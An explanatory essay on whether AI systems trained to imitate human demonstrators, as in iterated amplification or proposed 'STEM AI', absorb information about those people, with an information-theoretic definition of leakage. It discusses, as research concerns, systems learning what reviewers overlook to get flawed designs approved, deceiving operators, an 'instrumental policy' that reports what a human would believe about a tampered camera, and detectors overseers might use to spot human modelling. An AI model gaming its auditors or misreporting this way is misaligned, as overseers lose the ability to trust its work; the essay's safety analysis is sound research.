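# Side channels in human-imitation training: what a system can learn about its human demonstrators beyond the task

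## Imitating human reasoning, and the objection that it carries more than the task

Imitation learning trains an AI system to predict and reproduce what a person, called the demonstrator, did in each of many recorded situations. The recordings contain information about the demonstrator as well as the task, such as which steps the person finds easy, what they leave out, and where they tend to make mistakes. A side channel is an unintended route by which demonstrations carry information about the demonstrator that the task does not require. Leakage is the part of that information that reaches the trained system.

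Learning about people through imitation is not a major concern for most uses of AI, because a chatbot or an office assistant has to know a good deal about people anyway. It matters more for STEM AI, a proposed kind of system that designers would train only on science, engineering and mathematics problems and keep from thinking about anything else, including people. Advocates hope this would make the system easier to oversee and less able to manipulate anyone. But if it learns mathematics by copying mathematicians, it may also learn something about them.

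### How imitation learning works

Researchers collect pairs of situations and the responses a person gave in them, then adjust a model until it gives those responses high probability in those situations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write the collection as D = {(s, a)}, where s is a state and a is the action the expert took there. The model learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every state. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, goes back to the late 1980s and to driving systems such as ALVINN, which mapped visual input directly to control commands.

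*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the objective of behavioural cloning in its usual form:

$$\arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log f_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here f is the model, θ is its adjustable numbers, and the expression in brackets is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. Training searches for the θ that maximizes the average of these logarithms.

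If 70 percent of demonstrators solve a certain quadratic equation by factoring and the other 30 percent use the quadratic formula, a model that gives factoring the probability p scores 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.7. The best possible imitator therefore reproduces the split among the demonstrators, which is a fact about them and doesn't help solve quadratics. The objective has no term that separates the part of a response that solves the problem from the part that only reflects how this person works. It also rewards reproducing the demonstrators' mistakes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that experts who perform suboptimally can introduce bias and errors into the dataset, which the learner may then replicate.

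*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents inverse reinforcement learning alongside behavioural cloning as another way to learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, a numerical account of what the expert was trying to achieve, and then looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inferring the demonstrator's aims is an explicit part of this method, whereas behavioural cloning trains the system only to copy what the person did, so anything it learns about the person is incidental.

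### Answers, actions and reasoning traces

Whoever builds the dataset decides what counts as a response, and that choice affects how much the response can reveal about the demonstrator. If the dataset keeps only final answers, every competent demonstrator who solves 3x + 5 = 20 contributes the same "5", which reveals almost nothing about who solved it. Wrong answers reveal more, as do answers to questions with several acceptable replies. If the dataset keeps actions, it may include each keystroke, pause and correction. If it keeps reasoning traces, it includes the demonstrator's written steps, such as subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 3, and perhaps a remark or a final check that another person would have left out.

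Meta's Model Capability Initiative, a recent attempt to collect actions, set out in 2026 to log employees' work on their computers. A spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta later suspended the programme after staff protested and an internal leak exposed the collected information, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The episode is good evidence that people regard such recordings as being about them, but it doesn't show what a model trained on the recordings would have learned, which is harder to find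 out.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Ordinary imitation cannot teach a system to do what no demonstrator can do. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for overcoming that limit, developed in detail in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). In the amplification step, a person, H, breaks a question into subquestions. Copies of the current model, X, answer the subquestions, and H uses their answers to decide how to answer the original question. H with several copies of X can do somewhat better than X alone. In the distillation step, X trains on the team's answers until it can produce them without the team. H then works with copies of the improved X on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.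 *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitative version as continually training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

A person's habits could enter this scheme at two points. X is trained only on questions and final answers. But to save the human's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a "human predictor", H′, on transcripts of the whole process, including the subquestions H chose to ask. H′ then stands in for H when the system generates training data for X, so H′ learns from something close to a reasoning trace. Christiano and colleagues keep a human in the loop because the tasks they have in mind have no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the human combines the subanswers, which "usually involves both facts and value judgments".

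Their experiments cannot show whether any of this leaks, because no human took part. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a directed graph with 64 vertices, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of H. The method worked, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples.

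### What counts as a human model

A human model is any part of a system that represents how people think, behave or judge well enough to predict them. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, popularised the term in this debate. They apply it both to systems that learn human preferences from what people say, do or approve of, and to systems that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour without aiming to capture preferences. One of their examples is a model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

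Under such a broad definition, IDA involves human modelling, and Kumar and Garrabrant list it among the approaches that have this "built into the basic setup". They add that some of the technical results might carry over to a setting without human models if an independent algorithm replaced the human source of feedback, which is in effect what the 2018 experiments did. They also wrote that some aspects of human cognition may be worth copying to improve performance, and that those aspects may bring along a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. Garrabrant would hear a similar objection two years later.

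Any system that imitates people well is a human model in a limited sense, since it predicts what they would do on the task. How much more information about them it contains is an open question.

### The exchange between Hobson and Garrabrant

On 28 February 2021, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind recorded a conversation about whether safety researchers should put more work into AI systems that do little or no human modelling. Garrabrant thought the idea was neglected. Shah was more hopeful about systems that learn from people under close oversight, and proposed treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10.

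Early on, Garrabrant described a way IDA might score low on that scale. There may be a core of good decision-making that is not peculiar to humans, which people can use but cannot write down as code. A system that copied only people's use of that core would gain the skill and learn little about the people. Garrabrant did not claim that such a core exists, and immediately raised a difficulty. Even for a task as impersonal as solving differential equations, IDA also requires humans to do some oversight, and that oversight might carry "the richness of being human" into the system.

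The matter came up again when an audience member asked why the discussion had taken IDA as the main alternative. Garrabrant replied that it was among the best plans available, partly because it seemed possible to do it without "the core of humanity" inside. Donald Hobson, a participant, asked which IDA that meant, since one could start from Deep Blue, the chess computer, and amplify that. He thought IDA that began with humans would obviously have a core of humanity. Garrabrant meant the version with humans, provided that they had learned to follow a sufficiently reliable algorithm.

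Hobson objected that even then "there will be side channels". Hobson began an example, "Suppose the humans are solving equations", but Garrabrant answered before it was finished. Garrabrant agreed that the side channels exist in theory and would be a worry in the limit, but said that one might be able to "have the system watch itself", and might get far enough to produce something great before the channels interfered. Hobson replied, "Fair enough."

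The exchange takes up only a few lines of a very long transcript, and neither speaker developed the point there. Hobson never said what the channel would carry, but the example can be extended. Two people can apply the same rule to the same equation and still differ in notation, in the order of their steps and in what they think too obvious to write down. Garrabrant did not say what a system would look for when it watched itself, or what would count as interference.

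Later in the discussion, Garrabrant suggested that IDA, properly understood, should work almost as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the humans. Hobson objected that aliens would not know English, and that the system gets its English from the people in it. Garrabrant replied that the swap should make no difference for physics, and that for social problems the system should get facts about people separately from the skill of breaking problems up, but added, "I also might be wrong." The thought experiment still gives a rough criterion for leakage. If something in the trained system would have been different with competent aliens as demonstrators, and it does not help with the physics, it is information about humans.

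The other passage concerns the hope that a strict procedure will keep the demonstrators' own traits out of the trained system. Joe Collman, another participant, asked what happens if people do not always follow their instructions. Garrabrant thought that training can be made robust to occasional lapses, but that if people reliably depart from the instructions on a certain type of question, the trained system will too. Existing techniques for cleaning up demonstrations suggest why. In one that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, researchers train an ordinary imitator, then train a new one with more weight on the actions to which the old one assigned high probability, and repeat. This suppresses noise, but it would tend to strengthen a habit that the demonstrators share, because the first imitator will have assigned that habit a high probability. A strict procedure should therefore remove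 a good deal of individual variation but do much less about traits shared by everyone who follows it.

### Four claims to test

The exchange mixed several claims that need different evidence. One is that the channel exists, which is a claim about data. It is true if records of people doing the task vary with who the people are in ways the task does not require, and one can check this without training an imitator. Garrabrant immediately conceded that the channel exists.

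The channel's existence doesn't guarantee that a learner will use it. There is reason to expect that it will, because the training objective rewards anything that improves prediction, but a model with little capacity or few examples may gain more from learning the algebra. A learner can also copy a habit, such as subtracting before dividing, without representing the person who prefers that order.

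A system can also use what it learns about its demonstrators without harming anyone. Knowing that mathematicians like to factor does not teach it how to deceive one. Garrabrant's reply depends on this gap, and on the system becoming capable enough to do something valuable before it learns enough about people to be dangerous. Garrabrant did not estimate how fast the system's capability or its knowledge of people would grow.

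Another claim is that self-monitoring, in which a system checks its own computation for human modelling, can keep leakage low. Garrabrant's other remarks in the same conversation were much less hopeful than the reply to Hobson. Garrabrant guessed that researchers might be able to distinguish a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans if they really tried for the next twenty years.

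## The case for AI systems that do not model humans, and the case against

Researchers have given several reasons for wanting an AI system that has little information about people, and the reasons differ in how much leakage would undermine them. Picking up the demonstrators' taste in notation hardly matters if the worry is that the system might simulate a suffering person, but it could interfere with a plan to stop the system whenever it models people.

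### Keeping part of the world out of a system

In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described the general idea. An epistemic exclusion keeps an AI system from modelling some chosen part of the world, or allows it only a limited kind of model there. If the system can modify itself, it must also have no motivation to undo the restriction.

Keeping a system from modeling one subject, such as humans, is difficult because most facts bear on many others. Yudkowsky asks how one would build a system that predicts everything in the world except the contents of your basement. Those contents affect things like the electricity bill, so a system that tries to predict the bill will tend to build what is in effect a model of the basement. Yudkowsky's other example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician could find out by adding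 the digits, which sum to 9 and so show that 333 is divisible by 9, or by multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. Preventing this would mean blocking parts of ordinary arithmetic. But Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion need not be perfect, only good enough for its purpose.

Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of excluding human minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a system with that restriction. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an AI system that pursues limited goals its user gives it. A behaviorist genie does not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The restriction covers the minds of its programmers, other AI systems and even distant civilisations. Such a system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, which might be enough for some very important achievements.

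One design for a behaviorist genie would have the system detect its own attempts to model minds. Another would build the system only from algorithms its makers understand, and give it no ability to improve itself and little capacity to model people. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the system could think about it, but Arbital warns that this would take a great deal of vigilance, especially if the system tried to open a new subject every second.

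Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes STEM AI, in which designers restrict the training problems and use transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a network is computing, to check that the model keeps to its subject. Hubinger points out that a model that reasons only about its own problems could still create other models that reason about the outside world. The model could also learn about people through side channels if its training data includes their worked answers.

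### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns how people check a system's work. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good after limited time to think. In their account, human models are models of these procedures.

One example is an advanced AI system that designs mass transit for a new city. The engineers first run it on invented data, then on more outlandish data to test whether it still works well. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to use the system for the real city.

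The engineers can judge the designs only by how they look. A system that has learned about transit and nothing about people can make a design look good mainly by making it good. A system that has also learned what people approve of can use that knowledge to make a design look good without improving it, so the engineers' approval is weaker evidence of quality. Kumar and Garrabrant express this as mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement of the people auditing them, so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

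Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design then has about a 69 percent chance of being good. If the system learns what reviewers tend to miss, and they approve half of its bad designs as a result, that chance falls to about 31 percent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

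A fairly small leak of information about the demonstrators could defeat this argument if the system learned from it which faults reviewers overlook, even without a rich picture of human psychology. Reasoning traces may contain that information because they include the demonstrators' skipped steps and uncorrected mistakes, and the people who check the system's work may well have the same habits.

Knowledge of humans does most harm when training rewards a system for winning their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that some pressure of this kind exists even without human models. If engineers repeatedly reject flawed designs, debug the system and try again, they will tend to select versions whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from training that optimises for approval directly.

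However, excluding human models may also make a system harder to audit. In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that does not learn how to reason from people must find its own way of reasoning, through a search something like evolution, and that people might find the result alien and hard to understand. The engineers would gain an independent check on the transit design but lose much of their ability to follow how the system arrived at it.

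### Risks from bugs

The next argument assumes that the first very capable system will probably differ from what its designers intended, because they made a coding error or were confused about what they were doing. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows. Kumar and Garrabrant think that faulty behaviour is more dangerous when it depends on human preferences than when it doesn't. They want every system close to the intended design to be safe as well, and they think this is easier if the system contains little information about what people want.

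One risk is that the system ends up pursuing wrongly encoded values. Kumar and Garrabrant ask what would happen if someone got a plus or minus sign wrong in the system's objective. OpenAI once made this mistake on a small scale while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that. If a system's objective were about abstract puzzles, reversing it would at least not direct the system toward what people most dislike.

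Leakage of working habits would not bring this risk back. The system would have to learn what people value and then pursue an objective defined in terms of those values. Records of people solving equations help it little with learning the values and not at all with pursuing such an objective. A reader of the 2019 essay objected instead that it isn't clear which failure is worse. A system that cares only about puzzles would have no scruples about threatening people to get what it wants, whereas a system with slightly wrong human values might keep some compassion.

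Manipulation is the danger most people would think of first. Breaking into secure systems, hiding intentions and deceiving operators are all easier with a good psychological model of the people involved. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models humans into one that manipulates them. One reader thought this sounded like magical thinking, arguing that if a police data scientist fitted a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, nobody would worry that the model was close to committing a crime they couldn't solve.

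The crime model example is a fair reply to the claim in its broadest form. But that model is crude and cannot act, so the example is less relevant to a capable system with an accurate model of its operators. Leakage matters here only if the system learns enough to predict how people will respond to what it tells them. Learning that a demonstrator prefers factoring to the quadratic formula is far from enough, though a collection of tutors' explanations with the students' replies would bring the system much closer.

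Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that if a system accurately represents human values and cares about satisfying them, other actors can gain leverage over it by threatening those values. Leakage has little bearing on this, since a system can know what its demonstrators care about without caring about it too. The objection is that this vulnerability isn't really a flaw, because anyone who has goals, human or machine, is open to threats against them.

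### Mind crime and unexpected agents

The other two arguments in the 2019 essay depend on the idea that modelling people could produce something like a person. Bostrom's term "mind crime" refers to the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation. If a system models people in enough detail, its models might share whatever makes people matter morally, including the ability to suffer. Worked mathematics is unlikely to leak nearly enough detail about its authors for this to happen. A model can predict that someone will subtract before dividing without simulating anyone's experience.

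Unexpected agents are parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant note that predicting someone who plans can turn into a search among planners, which might find one with the wrong goals. For this risk, the type of demonstration matters more than the amount of information it carries. Copying routine algebra shouldn't require a model of a planner, but copying how a mathematician chooses what to try next might. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

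Keeping a system from modelling humans might also increase the risk that unwanted agents appear inside it. Garrabrant said in 2021 that a system searching for its own way to reason has a richer space of possibilities to explore, which increases this danger. Hubinger expects STEM AI to have the opposite effect, because modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become an agent itself. Neither offered evidence about which effect is larger.

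### Telling physics from people

The 2019 essay was mostly about what a system with human models might do. By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become a concern about whether overseers could see what a system was doing.

Garrabrant guessed that researchers might, with twenty years of work, learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about humans. But Garrabrant saw no hope of distinguishing a model that is trying to manipulate a person from one that is modelling the person for legitimate reasons. Both would contain detailed representations of what the person believes and how the person will react, and would differ only in what the system does with those representations. Garrabrant therefore wanted to forbid all human modelling, not just manipulation, so that overseers would only have to enforce the first, easier distinction.

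Leakage threatens this argument more than the others. Suppose that overseers have a detector that goes off whenever a system's computation involves information about people. If the system learned algebra from human demonstrators and absorbed some of their habits, the detector may go off during ordinary algebra. The overseers could make it less sensitive, but then it might miss some real human modelling. Or they could investigate each alarm to find out whether the modelling was harmless, which is the task that Garrabrant considered hopeless. They may be able to tolerate quite a lot of leakage if the detector can recognise habits of notation as separate and harmless, but very little if it only measures how much the system's computation has to do with people.

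Shah agreed that oversight gets harder the closer a system's proper work comes to manipulation, but was much more optimistic about oversight in general. Gurkenglas, another participant, pointed out that a system could reason about agents in general without knowing anything about humans, and that this alone might lead it to attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents is already scary, though less so than thinking about humans, and worried that any very powerful system might have to do it. Shah thought that general reasoning about agents would probably have to be forbidden too. That would make the boundary harder for overseers to police and the system less capable.

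Readers of the 2019 essay had raised another difficulty, closer to the problem of side channels. If designers push hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling, what remains may be mostly implicit and hard to understand. An obvious component for predicting people is at least easy to inspect. A system could contain less knowledge of people and still be harder to check if that knowledge is spread through the way it does algebra.

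### What such a system would give up

Shah's main objection to the 2019 essay was that a system without human models would be much less useful. Shah argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things the system might do, so picking the right one of N possible behaviours takes log₂ N bits. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 behaviours, but a real task allows vastly more behaviours than that. A general rule such as "other things being equal, prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. Shah expected the most useful systems to be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want, and such a system understands people well.

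The objection is strong for a task like designing a transit system and weaker for proving a theorem, where the theorem's statement already defines success. Shah accepted in 2021 that some scientific work, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures, doesn't need human models. But Shah would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from people is much easier than rediscovering how to reason.

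Even if such a system worked, people would still have to decide what to do with it. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves ask how a solution to theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a good future. If the system cannot consider how society will respond to its actions, people must devise the plan themselves and use the system only for its technical abilities. Shah thought that research on such systems would matter only if their developers were in a position to give up performance, either because the world had coordinated or because one group was far ahead of everyone else. A sceptical commenter on Arbital's page similarly argues that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety, and adds that if a system becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it.

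Hubinger was more hopeful about what STEM AI could do. Progress on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic benefits, cure major diseases, and perhaps give its developers enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe. But STEM AI could not help with that safety work directly, because aligning an AI system with people requires thinking about people, which STEM AI must not do. Hubinger called this a drawback that none of the other ten proposals has, and worried that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. Its developers might reduce the danger by focusing on technology that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, but Hubinger was unsure that this would work. Garrabrant also mentioned brain scanning as a possible use, but did not know how to get there from solving differential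 equations.

Shah also thought that avoiding human models would mean giving up a valuable form of oversight, in which people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers. Shah accepted during the conversation that this process feedback gives the system more information about people, but still considered it worth having.

Shah's last objection was that the safety of a STEM AI might not last as systems become more capable. Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer than the alternatives, since it wouldn't know enough about people to deceive them. But a far more intelligent system with goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would discover people there, and might quickly learn enough about them to act against them. Having kept information about people out of its training would then be of little use.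 Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on STEM AI forever, and that it would only delay the problem until people had better tools.

Shah considered the IDA approach more than a hundred times as likely to work as STEM AI. Garrabrant didn't claim that STEM AI was likely to work either, only that its risks were different in kind and that few people were studying them. That is a reasonable case for some research on the subject, but it gives no reason to expect the research to produce a competitive system.

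### Hiding facts from a capable learner

Paul Christiano, who proposed IDA, considered a related idea in 2021 and mostly rejected it. He considered a system that people want to train to answer questions honestly. If they reward answers that agree with what a well-informed person would say, a policy of predicting what a human would say will do just as well in training. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. It gives the same answers as an honest policy as long as the human is right. Suppose someone has tampered with a camera so that it shows a locked safe, while other data available to the system show that the safe is empty. An honest system would answer that the safe is empty, but a system following the instrumental policy would answer that everything is fine, because a person watching the camera would say so.

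If the system had almost no information about people, the instrumental policy would be hard to carry out, and training might produce honest answers instead. Christiano agreed that this would hinder one route to the instrumental policy, in which a system reuses an existing model of humans to answer questions. Having no information about humans would block that route completely. But he thought that in practice some information would inevitably leak in, because even the objects people make reveal something about how they think and which concepts they find natural. A moderate amount of leakage might be fine, but he would have been "quite uncomfortable" relying on that.

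A system could also learn to translate between its own picture of the world and the human one, even if other information about humans is hidden from it. The answers people give during training already contain enough information for this, and no one can hide them from a system while training it to answer questions.

Christiano's broader objection was that the approach amounts to security through obscurity, which means protecting something by keeping the details of its defences secret. It depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps getting better at working things out. A few scattered clues about mathematicians may be useless to today's system but quite informative to a later one. This seriously complicates setting a safe level of leakage, because that level would have to fall as the learner improved. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the system had a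 good model of humans, and was willing to return to hiding information only if those methods failed.

### The mathematical systems of 2026

AI systems are now far better at mathematics than when any of these people wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

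Claude is not a STEM AI. Anthropic writes in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), its system card for two models released in June, that it trained them on public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then trained them further to behave as an assistant with particular values, and it pays workers to choose between responses to help improve its models. Alpöge may have used a different version, but it would be strange if Anthropic had trained that one without human text. An earlier result also suggests that Claude relies on human work. In August, an unreleased Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits decades of research by mathematicians that Claude drew on.

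The evidence about OpenAI's systems is less direct. OpenAI attributes the results in its October *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to an internal frontier model. In December it released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Companies normally begin training frontier models on enormous amounts of human writing, and it would be surprising if OpenAI had made an exception here.

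These results show that AI can do mathematical research of the highest order, but not that it can do so without modeling humans, because the systems learned from a great deal of human writing. They fit Shah's expectation that learning from people would usually be the easiest way to get good reasoning. They don't show that it is the only way, since a company whose models already prove famous conjectures has little reason to start again without human text.

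The same results weaken the argument from independent audits, at least within mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and MoveTheNeedle.news reports that two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. Knowing what mathematicians find convincing does not help a model get a false step past Lean, so people can audit a proof independently without restricting what the model knows about them. They cannot do the same for a transit system, because no proof checker exists for one. Even in mathematics, they still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, and to judge anything outside it. In the Poincaré case, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while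 the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

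## Defining and measuring leakage

The term "side channel" comes from computer security. The time and electricity a computer uses to encrypt a message can depend on the secret key. NIST's *side channel*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, covers attacks that infer a secret from such by-products, which also include memory use and electromagnetic emissions. *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses* (Szefer, 2018) explains how timing can reveal a key. Processors take longer to multiply than to add, and some encryption programs use different instructions depending on the bits of the key. Someone who times such a program can work out part of the key, although the program never outputs it.

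A covert channel can use the same by-products as a side channel, but someone deliberately sends a message through it. The idea goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who runs another person's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even with the obvious routes blocked, the program could encode the data in the bill for its services, or switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use so that another program on the same machine could read the message from changes in speed. NIST's definition of a covert channel requires "two cooperating entities", whereas in a side channel, as Szefer puts it, the sender does not intend to communicate.

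Mathematicians who solve equations for a dataset are not trying to tell the trained system about themselves, so Hobson was right to call this a side channel. It would become a covert channel if a demonstrator deliberately used odd notation to plant a message. That would be harder to stop than an unintentional habit, because the demonstrator could try another way to send the message if one were blocked.

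Unlike a side-channel attack, imitation training doesn't need an attacker who wants the secret, because the objective already rewards the model for picking up anything that helps it predict the demonstrator. The demonstrator's habits also appear in the record that the system has to learn from, so a reasoning trace is more like Lampson's bill, which the owner must receive, than like the hum of a processor. Lampson's remedy for the bill was "masking", which means letting the customer decide what goes into it. Garrabrant's condition that the humans follow a reliable algorithm would work in a similar way, since the designers would then dictate the notation and the order of the steps. But Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and people's written reasoning probably varies in more ways than an operating system did in 1973.

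### A definition in bits

Let T be the task, including the particular problems and instructions. Let H be the facts about the demonstrator that someone might want to keep out of the system, D the demonstrations, and M the trained model. Leakage is then the mutual information between the model and the facts about the demonstrator, given the task:

$$I(M;H\mid T) = S(H\mid T) - S(H\mid M,T)$$

Here S is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the demonstrator after seeing only the task, and the second is the same reader's uncertainty after also examining the trained model. Leakage is the difference. The definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which causes some problems later.

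Without conditioning on the task, the measure would count a lot of harmless information as leakage. If A's worksheets contain only quadratics that factor neatly and B's contain only ones that don't, a model trained on A's work will factor more often than one trained on B's, but the difference comes from the worksheets. Someone who knows the worksheets would expect this difference and learn nothing about A from it.

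If the demonstrations are the model's only source of information about the demonstrator, leakage cannot exceed the information in the demonstrations:

$$I(M;H\mid T) \le I(D;H\mid T)$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Training is a computation on the demonstrations, so it can lose information about the demonstrator but not add any. The bound is convenient because developers can estimate its right-hand side from the records alone, before training.

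It fails for a pretrained model, because pretraining is another source of information about the demonstrator. Most directly, the pretraining text may already include a mathematician's papers and forum posts. But even a model that has never encountered this mathematician may have learned a great deal about similar people. If there are 1,024 equally common kinds of mathematician, ten bits are enough to identify one, and a few pages of worked algebra might well supply them. A model that starts from random weights can do little with those bits beyond the algebra. A pretrained model can use them to draw on what it may already have learned about how that kind of person argues, what they find convincing and which mistakes they overlook.

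Writing W for what the model learned in pretraining, the correct bound is

$$I(M;H\mid T) \le I(D,W;H\mid T)$$

and nobody can calculate its right-hand side from the demonstrations alone. So the simple bound works for a STEM AI that learns from nothing except demonstrations, but not for a language model that a company later trains on mathematicians' work.

### Two people solving quadratics

Suppose that A and B solve the same list of quadratic equations, and a developer records only whether each solution begins with factoring or with the quadratic formula. A tries factoring first 80 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. Before the developer sees which method was used, a given trace is equally likely to come from A or B.

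A reader who doesn't know the author expects factoring 55 percent of the time, the average of 80 and 30. The entropy of the opening move is then

$$-0.55\log_2 0.55 - 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.993 \text{ bits}$$

The same formula gives 0.722 bits for a reader who knows that A wrote the trace, and 0.881 bits for a reader who knows that B did, which average to 0.802. The mutual information between one trace and its author is the difference:

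$$0.993 - 0.802 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who guesses A after seeing factoring and B after seeing the formula will be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Now suppose that A wrote all the traces and the reader has to work out which of the two it was. Each time the solution begins with factoring, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, and each time it begins with the formula they fall by a factor of 0.2/0.7. Taking logarithms turns these factors into bits of evidence that add up from trace to trace. The average per trace is

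$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 1.132 - 0.361 \approx 0.77 \text{ bits}$$

Twenty traces therefore give about 15.4 bits on average, or odds of roughly 44,000 to 1 in favour of A. If B wrote the traces instead, each would give slightly more evidence, about 0.84 bits.

The 15 bits measure evidence, or how lopsided the odds between the two possible authors have become. Mutual information instead measures how much uncertainty has been removed, so it can never exceed the entropy of the thing in question, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If two people are equally likely to have written the traces, the author's identity has one bit of entropy, and twenty traces cannot carry more mutual information than that. They carry about 0.97 bits, and a reader who guesses the more likely author from all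 twenty will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Evidence in bits keeps growing with more traces even after the author is practically certain.

The imitator also learns the habit. Because the order of the traces doesn't matter here, the share that begins with factoring contains everything they reveal about the author, and the best possible imitator reproduces that share exactly. Anyone who can read the imitator's probability of starting with factoring learns as much about the author as they would from the traces, so leakage reaches its upper bound. If the developer had kept only the roots of each equation, and both people always got them right, leakage would be zero.

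The example treats the traces as independent. A real person might factor all morning and switch to the formula when tired, and correlated traces like those would generally reveal less. The example also uses only one yes-or-no feature of each solution, whereas a full reasoning trace has dozens and could reveal more.

### The objections from 2021

Garrabrant brought up mutual information in the 2021 conversation as a rough guide to what overseers might be able to check. An overseer who couldn't follow what a system was thinking might still be able to tell whether its internals had mutual information with what humans do. Several participants saw problems with this idea.

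Hobson thought that mutual information was too low a bar, because almost everything has some mutual information with people. A system that has learned physics, for example, shares information with physicists simply because both reflect the same physical world. Hobson suggested measuring something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe. The definition above similarly conditions on T, though T covers only the task. Garrabrant agreed that mutual information should not itself decide whether a system is modelling humans.

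Conditioning removes only part of the objection. Light from the people in a room leaves microscopic traces on a computer's case as well as its camera, so the case may carry a good deal of information about them, but nobody would worry about that. The number of bits also doesn't measure danger. Given Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits, a system with ten bits about which errors its reviewers overlook is probably more worrying than one with a thousand bits about its demonstrators' handwriting. The formula allows for this if H contains only the facts that matter for a particular risk, but someone has to specify those facts in advance.

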